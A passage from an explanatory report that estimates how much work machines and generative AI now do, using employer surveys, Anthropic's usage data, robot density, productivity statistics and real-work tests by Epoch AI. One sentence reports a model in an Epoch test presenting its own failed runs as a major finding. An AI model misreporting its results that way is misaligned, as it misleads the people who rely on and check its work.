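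1.6 ÷ 5.7 = 28 percent.

If machines did 28 percent of every combined task, the machine share in 2024 would have been 22 + (30 × 0.28), or about 30 percent, barely more than employers reported in 2018. The percentage probably varies by task. When a driver uses a crane to lift a steel beam, for example, the crane does much more than 28 percent of the work. Employers counted 30 percent of tasks as combined when generative AI assisted about 4 percent of American work hours, so they presumably had mostly older technology in mind. For office work with generative AI, though, the 28 percent figure is a reason to doubt that machines do half of a shared task.

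### Records of what people ask AI to do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analyses how they are used in the Anthropic Economic Index. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February. They came from Claude.ai, its consumer website, and from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the database from which the Forum took its task categories, and sorts them by how the user works with Claude.

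Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document"), even if the user then asks for changes. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user develops a piece of work with Claude, has Claude check something or wants to learn. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai.

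These categories don't match the Forum's. A manager who has Claude write an email and then asks for a more casual tone is automating, by Anthropic's definition. An employer answering the Forum's survey would more likely call that a task done by a person and a machine together, since the manager decided what to write, judged the draft and sent it.

The split also depends on the product. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who produced a blog post in its chat products typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical session in Claude Code, its programming tool, had a single human prompt. The February data show a sharp fall in automation through the API and a small rise in augmentation on Claude.ai. By then, Claude Code had become a large part of API traffic, and it breaks a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate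 tasks. The fall in automation therefore may not mean that firms took work back from machines.

The Index's best-known figure measures coverage. In 49 percent of jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This is compatible with the much smaller figure of 6.3 percent of work hours in the workers' survey, because coverage accumulates from one edition to the next and a task can count as covered even if most people in the job still do it by hand. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a representative survey. In 40 percent of job tasks, at least one in five workers used generative AI, but in most of those tasks fewer than half did.

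Anthropic has data only on its own users, who are unusual. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, while computer and mathematical occupations account for 4 percent of American employment. Another 42 percent of conversations were personal and 12 percent were coursework. A bigger gap is that the records leave out work people do without AI, which even a perfect sample of AI users would also miss. A firm could automate 77 percent of its requests to Claude whether Claude does 1 percent of the firm's work or 40 percent.

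### Robots

The usual measure of automation in physical work is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, put the world average at 99 in 2018 and 162 in 2023, a rise of 64 percent.

Robot use has grown quickly, but robots still do a small share of factory work. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people, the robots' share would have risen from 2.9 percent in 2018 to 4.6 percent in 2023. Employers in the Forum's survey attributed 31 percent of physical and manual work to machines in 2018 and expected 44 percent by 2022. Robots alone can't account for either figure. Most of the machine work in a factory is done by conveyors, presses, packing lines and other equipment that the Federation doesn't count as robots.

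Robot density can't confirm or refute the forecast for physical work. It excludes construction sites, farms and hospitals, as well as the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses, which the Federation counts separately. It can also rise when a factory lays people off, even if the factory adds no robots.

### A check against productivity

Productivity statistics cover all technology and go back well before 2018. They don't show whether people or machines do each task, but if machines had taken over as much work as the Forum forecast, people should be producing far more per hour.

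The forecast of 52 percent for 2025 meant that people's share of task hours would fall from 71 to 48 percent in seven years. If the tasks and the output stay the same, and a machine hour replaces a human hour, people produce in 48 hours what used to take them 71. Output per human hour rises by

71 ÷ 48 − 1 = 48 percent,

or about 5.8 percent a year. (That both numbers are 48 is a coincidence.)

Official figures show that output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector grew by roughly 2 percent a year between 2018 and 2025, or about 15 percent in all. It grew more slowly in the euro area. Even if the official figures understate American growth by a full percentage point a year, the true rate would be only about half of what the forecast implies. This comparison works best for rich countries, because productivity in a country such as India also rises quickly as people move from small farms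 to factories and offices.

The calculation also works in reverse. If output per hour rises by 15 percent and machines account for the whole increase, the human share falls from 71 to about 62 percent, so the machine share in 2025 would be 38 percent. Splitting the combined tasks in the 2025 edition evenly gives a similar figure, 37 percent. The match is partly luck, because not all productivity growth comes from machines taking over tasks. American productivity grew about 2 percent a year over the long run before 2018, and some of that growth came from better-educated workers and better-run firms.

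The assumption that tasks and output stay fixed is the weak part of the check. Firms that free up their employees' time usually find something else for them to do. Suppose machines did take over 52 percent of the tasks of 2018, and people spent the 23 hours they saved on new work:

| What people do with the 23 hours | Rise in output per human hour over seven years (%) | Per year (%) |
|---|---|---|
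| They no longer work them | 48 | 5.8 |
| New work, as productive as their work in 2018 | 32 | 4.1 |
| New work that adds nothing to measured output | 0 | 0 |

The last row is extreme but not absurd. Extra compliance checks and longer meetings take time without adding to measured output, and statisticians find it hard to value better service. To bring 48 percent down to the 15 percent in the official figures, 54 to 60 percent of the freed time would have had to go into such work, depending on whether people spent the rest on productive new work or stopped working those hours. That is possible in some firms but seems unlikely across a whole economy. The productivity figures are therefore evidence against the 52 percent forecast, but they don't rule it out.

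Official productivity statistics are much less informative about generative AI. Bick and colleagues estimated in February 2025 that the time users saved implied a productivity gain of 1.1 percent for the whole workforce. A few months later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, remarked in *Frequent generative AI users report saving hours weekly at work* (2025) that official statistics showed no marked increase in productivity from the technology. The two findings don't really conflict, because a gain of about 1 percent spread over two years or more is easy to miss among the usual fluctuations in productivity growth, and some workers may spend the time they save on breaks instead of more work.

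### What models can do and what firms hand over

AI models have improved much faster than any of these measures of use. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the agent succeeds only if its version is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026.

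Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to a normal job by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee.

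In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

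A score of 82 percent doesn't mean that a firm can hand over 82 percent of the work, because somebody still has to catch the errors. In the October round, one model set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then it presented the failures as a major finding. If a report takes an analyst ten hours to write, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes four, the firm saves six hours and the task becomes a combined one in the Forum's terms. If the checking and repairs take eleven hours, the analyst is better off writing the report alone.

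Once a model reliably meets the full standard for a task, people mostly no longer need to check its work, and the task can pass to technology at once. For example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) dropped a basic chart-making task from the test in *We tried to automate Epoch* because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Because such tasks were dropped, the published scores understate how much of Epoch's work models can do. If models are just short of the standard on many tasks, the machine share could rise quickly after years of small changes, and a forecast that extends the past survey trend in a straight line would miss the rise.

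In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies reported few layoffs but less hiring. They also said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. All the companies were Claude customers, so the findings describe companies that have adopted AI, not firms in general.

At Anthropic, the extreme case, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked by August 2026, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Counted in hours, as in the Forum's 2018 report, that is a machine share of about 86 percent, even without including other software. But one employee can run several agents at once, and an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Human attention has become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their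 working week to read everything their agents write.
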